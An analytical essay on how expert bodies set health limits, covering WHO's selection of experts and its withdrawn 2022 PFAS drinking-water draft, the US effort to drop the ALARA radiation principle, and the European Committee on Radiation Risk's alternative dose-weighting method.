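WHO's *Call for Experts* (2025) invited applications for about twelve places on a group to advise its secretariat on PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a large family of long-lasting fluorine chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and fire-fighting foam. Applicants had six weeks to send a CV, a statement of their motives and a declaration of interests. WHO wanted people with an advanced degree, scientific publications and good English, and preferably some experience of WHO assessments. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. They receive no fee, but WHO pays for their travel, so a toxicologist from a poor country can attend a meeting in Geneva without her employer's help. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) relies on employers, which makes it harder for such experts to take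 part.

The secretariat also considers gender balance and the need for members from different regions, especially poorer countries. It sets no quotas, so the result depends on who applies and whom the staff prefer.

WHO's declaration form covers paid work, research grants, investments, patents, and expert testimony in court or before regulators. If staff find a conflict, they can exclude the expert, keep her out of part of the discussion, or let her take part with the interest disclosed. WHO's call for experts first requires members to be free of any "real, potential or apparent" conflict, but then allows conflicts that WHO believes it can manage. IARC, WHO's cancer agency, has a separate category for experts with conflicts, called invited specialists, who may share what they know but may not help decide the classification.

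The weak point in the rules is the discretion they give WHO staff. WHO selects members "in its sole discretion" and does not have to give rejected applicants a reason, so they cannot know whether the staff doubted their expertise, found a conflict of interest or disliked their published views. Most employers recruit in the same way, but the judgements of WHO's experts end up in other countries' laws. WHO also says only that it "may" publish the names and short biographies of those it selects. Unless it does, journalists and rival scientists cannot point out interests that members failed to declare.

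### The Guidelines Review Committee

WHO's checks on how its experts use evidence are fairly recent. *The use of evidence in WHO recommendations* (Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim, 2007) analysed interviews with directors or their delegates in 16 departments, which together issued close to 180 reports with recommendations each year. Nearly all the departments convened experts, but only a few had commissioned systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and judge them by criteria fixed in advance. Only one director reported grading the quality of the evidence.

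One director said the meetings involved a "weighing of values, which basically reflected the composition of the panel". Another said that consensus usually meant the lowest common denominator or the view of a "strong" person at the table. If that is how panels weigh values, the staff who pick the members have considerable influence over the advice, even if no member takes industry money. However, the interviews took place in 2003 and 2004, and the four documents that Oxman and colleagues examined closely were about treating patients, not limits on chemicals.

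WHO responded to this criticism by setting up a Guidelines Review Committee in 2007. According to *Implementation plans included in World Health Organisation guidelines*, the committee meets monthly and reviews each guideline twice, once as a plan and again before publication.

Sinclair, Isba and colleagues (2013), in *World Health Organization Guideline Development*, compared ten guidelines that the committee had approved with ten older ones from the same departments. On a standard checklist, the average score for rigour rose from 31% to 68%, and the average for editorial independence, which covers the handling of conflicts of interest, rose from 21% to 74%. The newer guideline scored substantially better in seven of the ten pairs, but showed little improvement or scored worse in the other three. The assessors knew which guidelines were newer, which may have raised their scores a little.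 The checklist measures how a group worked and what it disclosed, so a high score does not mean that the advice was correct.

The committee's authority was shaky at the time. One director called the process a "monstrous bureaucracy", and some departments avoided it by labelling their guidelines policy briefs or meeting reports. Sinclair and colleagues scored three documents that had not gone through the committee and found them no better than the old ones.

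The more recent *Using RIGHT (Reporting Items for Practice Guidelines in Healthcare)* examined guidelines that the committee had approved. Of these, 177 (97%) reported that contributors had declared their interests. In 140 of the 177, at least one contributor had a conflict, and 122 of those 140 described how WHO had handled it. WHO can rarely find a group of specialists with no ties, so its rules mostly cover how to handle conflicts rather than how to avoid them. The guidelines were much less open about criticism. Although 92% reported an outside review of the draft, only 31% mentioned how the group had dealt with the comments.

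Drinking-water values seem to follow a different route. WHO's *PFOS and PFOA in Drinking-water* (2025) gives a history of its draft on these two PFAS chemicals, listing meetings of a chemical working group, a peer review in 2021 and a public review in 2022. The history does not mention the Guidelines Review Committee, which normally sees a guideline at the planning stage. WHO might still have sent the committee the final text. But the chief complaint about the draft was that nobody had done a systematic review, an omission the committee exists to prevent.

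### The PFAS draft of 2022

WHO published the draft on 29 September 2022, after five years of work. It covered PFOS and PFOA, the two most studied PFAS. According to the legal news site JD Supra, WHO's experts decided that the health evidence was too uncertain to derive a safe level with confidence. They instead considered what water companies could reliably achieve with filters, and proposed provisional values of 0.1 micrograms per litre for each chemical and 0.5 for all measurable PFAS together.

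Three months earlier, in June 2022, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had gone in the opposite direction, issuing interim advice of 0.004 parts per trillion for PFOA and 0.02 for PFOS. The WHO figure of 0.1 micrograms per litre is 100 parts per trillion, 25,000 times the EPA's advice for PFOA and 5,000 times its advice for PFOS. Most of that gap exists because the EPA was estimating what would be safe, without considering what was achievable. When the EPA set enforceable limits in 2024, taking treatment and measurement into account, it chose 4 parts per trillion for each chemical, still 25 times stricter than WHO's draft.

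On 10 November, 116 scientists asked WHO to revise the draft significantly or withdraw it. In Green Science Policy Institute's *Scientists Letter* (2022), they accused WHO of omitting or obscuring strong evidence that the chemicals damage the liver, raise cholesterol, weaken the immune system and, in the case of PFOA, cause cancer. They also wrote that ordinary treatment routinely removes both chemicals to levels that laboratories cannot detect, so the limits of the technology could not justify 100 parts per trillion.

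The dispute over the immune system shows how much depended on the choice of evidence. Several studies had found that children with more PFAS in their blood produced fewer antibodies after vaccination. WHO's drafters doubted that this mattered, and pointed out that the United States had averaged fewer than one new case of diphtheria a year over four decades. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of more than 550 former EPA staff, replied on WHO's (2022) comment form that researchers use the response to a vaccine as a test of the whole immune system, so the rarity of diphtheria is irrelevant, and that WHO had itself recommended such tests in 2012. This reply is strong because a weakened immune system could do harm through other infections even in a country where diphtheria has almost disappeared.

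The network also found that WHO had held the health studies to a much higher standard than the engineering studies. Its experts dismissed hundreds of health papers as too uncertain, then based the value for PFOS and PFOA on two water-treatment studies and the value for total PFAS on two more.

The scientists' argument about cost was weaker. They wrote that the high cost of treatment was "not a valid justification" for a looser guideline and that manufacturers should pay. WHO's drafters had advised poorer water suppliers to deal with more urgent dangers first. A town whose water carries cholera will probably save more lives with chlorine than with carbon filters. How much cost should count is a judgement about what level of risk is tolerable.

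### Who wrote the draft

WHO had not named the people who prepared or reviewed its 2022 draft guidelines for PFAS in drinking water, and 116 scientists asked for their names, employers and possible conflicts of interest. In The New Lede's *Scientists speak out against WHO draft guidelines for PFAS in drinking water* (2022), Linda Birnbaum, a former director of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, said her impression was that the authors were people who "consult largely for industry". WHO replied that it would list the contributors in the final document.

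Birnbaum offered an impression, and neither she nor the letter identified an author with such a tie. The Environmental Protection Network pointed out more concretely that the drafters had relied on work by employees of 3M, which made PFAS, and on a 2022 review that 3M had paid for. But citing this research does not show that the drafters had financial ties to 3M, since a group without any ties might have cited the same papers. The two sets of critics overlapped, since Birnbaum signed both the letter and the network's comments.

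Nobody outside WHO could check the suspicion while the names were secret. WHO had also told reviewers that it would not post their comments, so the public could not see what any company or government had asked for. Secrecy may protect experts from lobbying while they work, but it also keeps outsiders from telling a biased draft from a cautious one.

IARC handles disclosure better. Its list of participants for its review of PFOA and PFOS (IARC, 2022) gave their interests by name, so readers can weigh them. Tony Fletcher, an epidemiologist who also signed the letter to WHO, reported giving expert opinions for plaintiffs in cases over PFOA in drinking water in Italy and the United States. He also reported giving one for the Australian government, which was defending a class action over fire-fighting foam from military airfields. As the Australian case shows, governments can be polluters too,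 so an expert who works for a ministry may have as awkward a tie as one who advises a manufacturer.

### Where the revision stands

WHO dropped the draft after receiving 25 sets of comments. It then started a broader assessment, so it never published the final document that was to name the contributors. WHO now promises values in 2027, ten years after it began.

The new process is much more systematic. WHO (2024) advertised for an expert group at the start of the work. Its consultants and advisers combined dozens of existing databases on where PFAS occur and how they affect health. *WHO Initiatives to Evaluate PFAS (Phase 1)* (Bhat, 2025) reported that this produced a shortlist of 18 chemicals and six kinds of harm. The six include cancer and effects on the immune system and liver, three of the subjects on which critics had attacked the old draft. Contractors are now collecting and grading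 the studies, with the advisory group's guidance, and will propose a range of health-based values. WHO will weigh what Bhat called "pragmatic aspects" only after that, to reach a final figure for water. Anyone will be able to compare the health-based values with the final figure and see how much WHO conceded to practicality. The ICRP does not publish both kinds of number for its limits.

The new process still lets WHO use studies that outside scientists cannot check. WHO's *Request for data on PFAS* (2026) asks governments, organisations and individuals for studies, especially unpublished ones, by the end of July 2026. WHO will not release confidential studies, and will publish only summaries or key studies. Manufacturers probably hold many of the unpublished studies. Ignoring this material would be worse, because a company could then keep an unfavourable result out of the assessment by not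 publishing it. But WHO could reasonably insist on the right to publish any study that affects a value.

Poorer countries suffer most from the delay. A signatory of the letter argues in *WHO's PFAS Guidance May Increase Global Health Inequities*, published by the American environmental group NRDC, that countries with few specialists often turn WHO's guidelines directly into law. WHO had planned to include PFAS in the third addendum to its drinking-water guidelines by early 2023. The addendum came out in 2026 without them, and Water Online (2026) reports that WHO has left PFAS to a planned fifth edition. Until then, WHO advises governments to keep PFAS in water as low as reasonably practical, stop non-essential uses, and balance the risk against others, such as not having enough water. This advice is close to the ALARA rule for radiation, but it has no upper limit.

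The draft had some influence even though WHO never adopted it. In Bloomberg Government's *Global PFAS Guidance Fuels Debate as EPA Tap Water Limits Loom* (2022), lawyers said they expected to raise the draft during the White House's review of the EPA's proposed limits. Opponents of a strict rule can use a lenient number from WHO whether or not it is final, which is a good reason for WHO to publish the authors' names with the draft.

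### Rules for companies and donors

Member states have tried to limit outside influence on WHO more generally. In 2016, after years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which covers companies, charitable foundations, universities and non-governmental organisations. Under the framework, WHO may not deal with the tobacco or arms industries. People who work for a company with an interest in an advisory group's subject may not sit on the group, although the group may question them. A company generally may not fund a project if it has a direct commercial interest in the outcome.

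WHO's conflict-of-interest rules would keep a 3M toxicologist off its PFAS group. The rules are harder to apply to a professor who occasionally advises 3M, because he does not work for the company and WHO has to rely on his declaration of interests. In 2016, campaigners complained about the industry ties of two academics on the panel that reviewed the weedkiller glyphosate.

While governments were negotiating the framework, public-interest groups objected that it treated a soft-drinks company and a patients' association as the same sort of partner, even though only the company wants to sell something. Supporters answered that WHO was already dealing with companies and foundations, and that common rules and a public register were better than private arrangements. The framework probably makes individual deals cleaner, but it also makes it normal for companies to be involved in WHO's work.

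Conflicts of interest in WHO's funding are harder to regulate than those of individual experts. Fixed dues from member states have covered less than a fifth of WHO's budget in recent years. Most of the rest comes from governments, foundations and other donors, who usually earmark it for purposes they choose. A donor that pays for work on polio or vaccines influences which questions WHO can afford to study, even if it has no influence on the experts' conclusions. In 2022 governments agreed to raise their dues in steps to half of the core budget by about 2030. That plan has become harder to carry out since the United States, one of the largest contributors, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave.

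The PFAS review depends on money from donors such as the European Commission, whose environment department helped pay for the first phase and is supporting the second. The Commission has an interest in the result, though not a commercial one, because European law already limits PFAS in drinking water and a much looser WHO value would embarrass the people who wrote those limits. The 2016 framework does not apply to this gift because the Commission is a public body. The more useful safeguard is that the money pays for searching and grading the evidence, which other scientists can repeat.

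### The agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency

Critics also say that WHO cannot speak freely about radiation because of an agreement it signed with the IAEA, which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The World Health Assembly approved the agreement in May 1959. A coalition called IndependentWHO campaigned against it, and from 2007 its members stood outside WHO's headquarters in Geneva every working day for about ten years.

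The critics rely mainly on a clause in the first article of the agreement between WHO and the IAEA. If either organisation plans a programme or activity on a subject in which the other has a substantial interest, it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". Critics argue that this gives the IAEA a veto, because WHO would need its agreement before studying the health of people near Chernobyl.

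The clause requires WHO and the IAEA to consult each other about starting programmes, not about publishing findings. It states the purpose of consulting but doesn't forbid either agency to go ahead if they fail to agree. The paragraph before it recognises the IAEA's primary responsibility for peaceful atomic energy, but "without prejudice" to WHO's right to concern itself with all aspects of international health work. WHO denies that the agreement subordinates it to the IAEA or affects its independence, and notes that it has similar agreements with other UN agencies.

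A clause can still influence people who misread it or want to avoid a quarrel, so WHO's record is better evidence than the text. In September 2005 the IAEA, WHO and other UN bodies announced that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from radiation released at Chernobyl. The following year, WHO published a report that added about 5,000 deaths among people in less contaminated areas, and IARC estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. These figures don't contradict the first because they cover larger populations, but an organisation under the IAEA's control would be unlikely to have published them. WHO's own 2013 assessment of Fukushima estimated that for girls exposed as infants in the most affected area, the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer would rise from about 0.75% to 1.25%.

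Critics can reply that the clause in WHO's agreement with the IAEA would do its harm by discouraging WHO from proposing studies in the first place, and nobody can count studies that were never proposed. The IAEA also has far more radiation staff than WHO. This may explain WHO's modest role better than the agreement does, and cancelling the agreement would not change the difference in staffing. Rewriting the clause to state plainly that it requires only consultation would have little downside for WHO and would remove the critics' best argument.

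### What member states control

Governments have much more power over WHO than over the ICRP. They approve WHO's budget and can change its rules on experts, as they did in 2016. They vote on Codex food standards but not on WHO guideline values, such as those for arsenic or PFOA in water, which WHO's secretariat publishes on the advice of its experts. Health ministries had until 11 November to comment on the PFAS draft, the same as campaign groups and manufacturers.

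Financial conflicts of interest are a good reason to keep governments from setting risk numbers. Many governments own water companies, and some have contaminated wells with firefighting foam from their own airfields. If governments voted on the value for PFOA, the result would affect how much some of them had to pay for water treatment or cleanup.

Someone in Ghana who dislikes a WHO value has some indirect influence over the people responsible for it. She can vote for the president, who appoints the health minister. The minister's delegation votes in the World Health Assembly on the Director-General, whose staff choose the experts. Her influence is tiny because Ghana has one vote among more than 190, but she has no comparable influence over the ICRP.

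## The objection that the numbers are too strict and bind nations

People with no influence over an expert body can still elect a government that rejects its numbers. The United States has begun to reject the ICRP's radiation numbers. The critics behind the change think the ICRP's system is too cautious and makes countries spend more and generate less electricity, whereas Morgan, Gofman and most of the ICRP's earlier dissenters thought it too lax.

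### The industry's complaint

The nuclear industry objects less to the dose limits than to what operators must do when doses are below them. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body, makes this complaint in its position paper *The Need for a Robust Basis for Changes to Radiological Protection Recommendations*. It accepts the ICRP's "fundamental role", but argues that people often misread ALARA, the rule that doses be as low as reasonably achievable, as "as low as possible". It says plants then keep cutting doses that are already very low, which adds cost and complexity without any measurable gain in health.

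The ICRP holds that nobody should introduce a source of radiation unless it does more good than harm. The association also thinks each revision of the ICRP's advice should pass the same test, taking into account its economic effects and other hazards. One example it gives is the lower limit for the lens of the eye, which it says took effect before plants had time to change their measuring equipment.

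This is a reasonable test, but the word "measurable" makes it hard for any reduction to pass. No study could be large enough to detect the extra cancers that the ICRP predicts at 1 mSv, so no improvement at that level will ever be measurable, even if the prediction is right. The industry argues more convincingly that any benefit to each person must be tiny, and that the money might save more lives if plants spent it on other hazards.

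### The scientific case against the linear model

The survivors of the atomic bombs received most of their dose in an instant, whereas a reactor worker receives it gradually over decades. Cells repair damaged DNA, and critics of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model argue that repair can keep up when the damage arrives slowly. If so, an estimate based on the survivors overstates the harm of slow exposure. In the blog post *Trump's NRC Executive Order*, Devanney calls LNT "biological nonsense" and claims it exaggerates the harm from a power-plant release by many orders of magnitude.

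Some critics go further and believe in hormesis, the idea that low doses are good for people. In 2015 some of them filed three petitions asking the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abandon the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. They also asked it to double the workers' limit to 100 mSv a year, give the public the same limit, and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* quotes their view that "it makes no sense" to reduce doses that may be beneficial. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

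Wagner, Kanter and colleagues (2025) make a more moderate version of the objection in *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*, which the Idaho National Laboratory produced for the US Energy Department. They report that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when people receive the dose slowly, even in parts of Kerala in India and Ramsar in Iran where natural radiation far exceeds the legal limits. They also cite the Health Physics Society, the American association of radiation protection professionals, which holds that below about 100 mSv above background the observed effects "are not statistically different from zero". They admit that the science is unsettled but argue that the balance of evidence no longer justifies the cost of the rules.

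A study that finds no effect is weak evidence of safety when the expected effect is too small for it to detect. Yearly doses also add up to 2 sieverts over a 40-year career at the American limit, and nobody disputes that 2 sieverts in a single exposure causes cancer. To call such a career safe, critics have to show that spreading out the dose removes nearly all the harm, which is a much stronger claim than that 100 mSv is harmless.

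Few workers come near such totals. Wagner and colleagues report that in 2022, 58% of the people monitored at American power reactors received no measurable dose, and none received more than 30 mSv. They see this as proof that ALARA has gone too far, though its defenders could say it proves the policy works. ALARA seems to hold American doses down far more than the limit does, so abolishing ALARA could matter more than changing the limit.

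### The American review

President Trump took up the critics' case in May 2025 in an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He blamed the NRC for the small number of new reactors since 1978. He wrote that models that assume no safe dose "lack sound scientific basis" and make plants guard against radiation below natural levels. He told the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which operators would have little more to do. He also wanted nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, and argued that other energy sources carry risks too, such as pollution.

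Two months later Wagner and colleagues proposed abolishing every ALARA requirement below the workers' limit of 50 mSv, and considering a limit of 100 mSv in future. They also proposed raising the public limit from 1 mSv a year to 5, partly because the average American already receives 6.2 mSv a year. That average includes medical scans, which patients accept for their own benefit. If the ICRP's estimated risk of 5% per sievert is right, 5 mSv a year for 70 years would cause about 1.75 fatal cancers per 100 people, compared with 0.35 at the present limit, but it would cause none if the critics are right about low doses.

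It is less clear what the Energy Department did about ALARA at the laboratories and weapons sites it runs. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections* (2025) quoted an unsigned memo that would remove the principle from the department's directives. Campbell, Jochim and Noble (2026), in *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*, describe a memo dated 9 January 2026 that presented the change as a way to "reduce the economic and operational burdens on nuclear energy". Camacho (2026), in *DOE kills radiation safety standard*, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had ended the use of ALARA. But on 16 January a spokesperson said that ALARA standards "have not been removed or modified", according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*. By July, McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts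 nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, was reporting that the department had stopped using the principle. These accounts are compatible if Wright made the decision in January and his staff took some months to carry it out.

In its proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC agreed with the president on ALARA but not on the science of low doses. It found no scientific consensus that there is a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis that put any such threshold at no more than 10 mSv, a fifth of the workers' yearly limit. The NRC therefore rejected a system based only on determinate limits and kept the linear model as the best one available. The proposal keeps the basic limits at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public.

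The NRC's proposal would remove ALARA, the rule that doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", from the regulations. The NRC argues that fear of enforcement has led operators to make every available reduction without asking whether it is reasonable, and that some companies spend far more than others to avoid the same dose. Under the new "graded approach", specific duties would apply at set doses below the limit. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a second traffic rule that tells drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour. The comparison only partly supports him, because drivers must slow down when conditions require it, and police can charge someone for doing 55 in thick fog.

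Other changes would allow higher doses. Committee to Bridge the Gap's *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026), from a group that opposes the rule, points out that a worker could receive 100 mSv in one year if the total over five years stayed within 250 mSv, which is two and a half times the ICRP's five-year limit. The group calculates that five years at this level would give cancer to 3 workers in 100, and a 35-year career to 1 in 20. These figures are inconsistent, since 3 in 100 every five years comes to about 1 in 5 over 35 years. The ICRP's 1990 estimate for workers implies about one fatal cancer per 100 workers after five years at this level. The rule would also remove the 5 mSv cap on the special public limits that companies can apply for.

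The NRC expects the changes to save industry about 9.5 million dollars a year. Divided among the country's more than 90 power reactors, that would be about 100,000 dollars each, a tiny fraction of the cost of running one. The estimate leaves out gains that the NRC could not quantify, and Nieh expects designers of new, smaller reactors to benefit most. But the estimate gives little support to Wagner and colleagues' hope that looser rules could "transform the economic landscape" for nuclear technology.

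Public comment closed on 31 August 2026. Trump's order called for final rules by late November, and Texas Public Radio reported that this one could take effect early in 2027. The NRC has been completing other parts of the order, including a rule on contested licence hearings described in National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

### A government's right to choose

Every limit contains a judgement about tolerable risk, so someone could accept all of the ICRP's science and still defend the American review. An elected government, which voters can remove if they dislike the result, has a better claim to make that judgement for its citizens than commissioners who choose their own successors. If a country without reactors may reasonably choose a stricter limit than the ICRP's, a country that wants many more reactors may choose a looser one.

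American citizens also have some power over the NRC that they lack over the ICRP. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the NRC must respond to "significant, relevant comments" before it issues a final rule. People can challenge that rule in court, but they cannot sue the ICRP for ignoring a good comment.

But Trump mostly did not argue that more electricity was worth a little more radiation. He mentioned the benefits, but he put the instruction to the NRC under the heading "science-based radiation limits" and told it that the existing models were flawed. The NRC then concluded that the linear model was still the best available. Elected politicians can present a judgement about tolerable risk as a scientific correction, just as the ICRP's critics accuse experts of doing.

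An election is also a weak form of consent to a radiation limit. Few people are likely to have chosen a president for his views on ALARA, and people who only buy the electricity may outvote those who live beside a reactor or work in one. Diana DeGette, a senior Democrat on health in the House of Representatives, called eliminating ALARA "reckless", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Congress could still reject the change, but only by passing a law that the president would probably veto.

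The United States can leave the international system more easily than most countries, but even the NRC has not left it completely. The NRC says it will keep the ICRP's three principles of justification, dose limits and optimisation (the current term for ALARA). It is deleting ALARA from its regulations, but proposes to treat compliance with them as evidence that operators apply all three principles. American companies that hope to sell reactors abroad may have to satisfy ALARA anyway, because their customers' regulators are likely to keep it.

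The United States has also withdrawn from WHO, for reasons that have little to do with risk numbers. In his January 2025 order, Trump accused WHO of mishandling the Covid-19 pandemic, failing to reform and giving in to political influence from member states. He also complained that the United States paid far more than China, which has a much larger population. WHO's guideline values never bound American regulators, so withdrawal gives them no new freedom. But the United States loses its vote in the World Health Assembly, and with it a share of governments' control over the staff who choose the experts.

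### Replies from radiation protection bodies

Werner Rühm, the ICRP's chair, addressed the Health Physics Society in July 2026 at a session on aligning American policy with global standards. According to the ICRP's summary of the speech (ICRP 2026), he defended LNT as "a practical framework for informing policy decisions under uncertainty" and said that protection should combine science with ethics and experience. This is a good reply to critics who demand proof of harm at 1 mSv, because a prudent rule does not need such proof, but it is weaker against the sovereignty argument, since a government may claim the right to decide how prudent to be.

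The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American advisory body, offered something closer to a compromise. In comments to the NRC, NCRP (2025) said it was willing to revisit its advice, including its view that a dose of 0.01 mSv a year is negligible. Such a floor would give ALARA the stopping point that Nieh says it lacks, but it is only a hundredth of the public limit. Wagner and colleagues would end ALARA for workers at 50 mSv, which is 5,000 times higher, and a regulator could choose many levels in between.

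Not all radiation specialists side with the ICRP. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that ALARA "was a fair idea" but had in practice forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that the principle already allows trade-offs, according to Fortune (2026), and warns that companies would lose an incentive to protect people.

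Several people on both sides wanted more research first. Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, supports nuclear power and had expected the NRC to clarify what "reasonable" means. The American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026) reports her view that the commissioners "need better data before they act". The America First Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, also asked the NRC for a scientific reassessment of LNT with a fixed deadline.

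### The experts a government chooses for itself

A government that sets aside the ICRP's advice still needs someone to work out the numbers. The proposal for a public limit of 5 mSv came from six authors at one laboratory, five of them certified health physicists, writing for a department that promotes nuclear power. Of the 20 reviewers they thanked, 12 worked for the laboratory or the department. The six authors were not elected either, and they come from a much narrower group than the ICRP's experts, who are drawn from around 40 countries.

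Trump's order also required the NRC to set up a team of at least 20 officials to draft the new regulations, and to cut its outside advisers on reactor safety to the legal minimum. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the advisory committee has nine members, out of a legal maximum of 15, and could fall to seven. Under a rule due to take effect in February 2027, the committee would also lose its authority to recommend new regulations and receive a reply within 90 days.

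These officials are more accountable than the ICRP because they work for an agency whose leaders the president appoints and Congress can question, but this also gives them more reason to tell the president what he wants to hear. On LNT, the NRC's officials disagreed with him and relied on outside experts to do so. Their proposal quotes the ICRP's 2007 recommendations on the evidence from the bomb survivors and draws on the American council's reviews. Without that work, they would have found it harder to tell an elected government that its view of the science was wrong.

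## The European Committee on Radiation Risk and other rival bodies

Some people who think the radiation limits are too loose founded their own committee, the European Committee on Radiation Risk (ECRR), because they had less official expertise to call on than the NRC had. Despite its official-sounding name, the ECRR is an informal group with no formal role in the European Commission or the European Parliament.

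### A committee founded to disagree

In 1997 the Green group in the European Parliament arranged a conference in Brussels about the 1996 Euratom directive, which had carried the ICRP's 1990 recommendations into European law. The directive also let industry recycle slightly radioactive waste into consumer goods. The Greens had tried to amend the draft with little success, and they wanted scientific advice from someone other than the ICRP. The conference created the ECRR to provide it.

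ECRR's *2010 Recommendations of the European Committee on Radiation Risk* (2010) describes a workshop held by the Parliament's technology assessment unit in February 1998, where the Canadian scientist Rosalie Bertell argued that the Cold War had left the ICRP biased towards the nuclear industry. Jack Valentin, the ICRP's scientific secretary, replied that the ICRP was independent and that anyone who doubted its advice was free to consult another group. Some members of the Parliament acted on this reply and, together with two charitable trusts, supported the ECRR's first set of recommendations, published in 2003.

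The committee's first chair was Alice Stewart, the British epidemiologist who had shown in the 1950s that X-raying pregnant women raised the risk of cancer in their children. Christopher Busby, the scientific secretary, has shaped its work more than anyone else. He edited the 2010 recommendations with four colleagues, and Green Audit, a small publisher and research group in Wales, issued them.

The ECRR's founders told it to assume nothing about earlier science and to stay independent of the ICRP, UNSCEAR and national agencies. But by the committee's own account, many people at the founding meeting believed that low doses from man-made radioactive material were making people ill and that the ICRP's model had failed to predict it.

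### How the ECRR calculates a dose

The ECRR and the ICRP disagree mainly about radioactive material that people swallow or breathe in. Alpha particles from a speck of plutonium in the lung cross only a few cells, so the cells beside the speck receive a large dose and most of the lung receives none. The ICRP averages the energy over the organ, or over the layer of tissue where cancers are likely to start, and multiplies the result by 20 because alpha radiation does more damage than X-rays for the same energy. The ECRR objects that the average describes hardly any real cell, because each cell is either hit or not.

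The ECRR starts with the ICRP's doses and multiplies them by two further sets of factors. The first reflects how the radiation arrives, for example in one decay or in two close together. The second reflects the chemistry of the element, above all whether it binds to DNA. The ECRR gives strontium-90, which nuclear explosions and reactors produce, a factor of 30 because it decays into a second radioactive atom, whose own decay may hit a cell that is still repairing the first injury. It multiplies this by 10 because strontium binds to DNA, for a combined factor of 300. Natural potassium-40 gets a factor of 1, so its dose stays the same.

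The ECRR also assumes twice the risk per sievert because it rejects the ICRP's practice of halving the estimate for low doses. The table compares the two methods for the same intake of strontium-90.

| | ICRP | ECRR |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1 mSv | 300 mSv |
| Risk of fatal cancer per sievert | 5% | 10% |
| Fatal cancers per 100,000 people | 5 | 3,000 |

The committee recommends a limit of 0.1 mSv a year for the public from all human activities, and 2 mSv for nuclear workers. Both are a tenth of the ICRP's figures, but the weighting makes the real difference far larger. A strontium-90 dose that the ICRP would put at about 0.0003 mSv, 3,000 times below its own public limit, would reach the ECRR's. The ECRR acknowledges that its limits would "severely curtail" the operation of nuclear power stations.

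The ECRR and the ICRP disagree much less about how much risk people should tolerate than about how much harm radiation does. By the ECRR's own estimate, someone who received its full public limit for 70 years would have a 70 in 100,000 risk of fatal cancer. By the ICRP's estimate, the risk at the ICRP's limit would be 350 in 100,000. The ECRR therefore accepts about a fifth of the risk that the ICRP does, while its estimate of the harm from strontium-90 is 600 times higher. Most of the dispute is factual, so evidence could in principle settle it.

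### The evidence for the factors

The ECRR argues that the atomic bomb survivors are the wrong people to study, because most of their measured dose came from outside the body and in an instant. It prefers studies of people exposed to fallout and to releases from nuclear sites. Children in Seascale, the village beside the Sellafield nuclear plant in north-west England, had far more leukaemia than the ICRP's model could explain. According to an analysis by Busby, babies exposed in the womb to Chernobyl fallout had 43% more leukaemia than expected. In northern Sweden, cancer rose by 11% for every 100 kilobecquerels of Chernobyl caesium per square metre of ground (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second).

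The ECRR concludes from these studies that the ICRP's estimates for some internal exposures are between 100 and 1,000 times too low. Seascale had about 300 times as many leukaemia cases as predicted. The committee treats this gap as a measure of the ICRP's error, which is valid only if radiation caused the leukaemia.

Britain's Health Protection Agency had good reasons to doubt that it did. Mobbs, Muirhead and Harrison (2010) report in *Risks from Ionising Radiation* that Seascale had 8 cases of leukaemia and related cancers among people under 25 between 1963 and 1992, compared with 0.65 expected from national rates. But clusters also occur far from any nuclear site. Fallon, Nevada, had 10 cases of childhood leukaemia in two years, compared with one expected, after a large influx of military personnel to a training base. Some researchers suspect that newcomers bring infections that trigger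 the disease in a few children.

The Chernobyl evidence is also weaker than the ECRR suggests. The strongest finding on infants came from Greece. Belarus received much more fallout, but the study there found a pattern that the agency considers consistent with existing risk estimates. The ECRR cites the same study in support of its own position.

Another of the ECRR's arguments is circular. The committee calculates that strontium-90 from weapons tests gave people in England and Wales a dose of 0.6 mSv by the ICRP's method, or 180 mSv by the ECRR's. Its model predicts about 11,800 extra cancer deaths a year from this, and the committee points out that cancer deaths rose by more. But the ECRR derived its weighting factors for fallout from the same cancer records, so the rise cannot confirm them. Smoking, later childbearing and wider screening also changed cancer rates over those decades. Mobbs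 and her colleagues cite a study of eleven large cancer registries, which found no wave of childhood leukaemia after the years of heaviest testing.

The size of the factors also depends on choices. The ECRR's table allows a factor of 20 to 50 for atoms that decay twice and 10 to 50 for elements that bind to DNA. The combined factor for strontium-90 could therefore have been as low as 200 or as high as 2,500.

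### What the reviewers said

In 2003 Britain's National Radiological Protection Board called the ECRR's method "arbitrary" and said it lacked a sound scientific basis. It also said the ECRR's report misrepresented the ICRP and made unsupported claims. The board was hardly neutral, since it had close ties to the ICRP.

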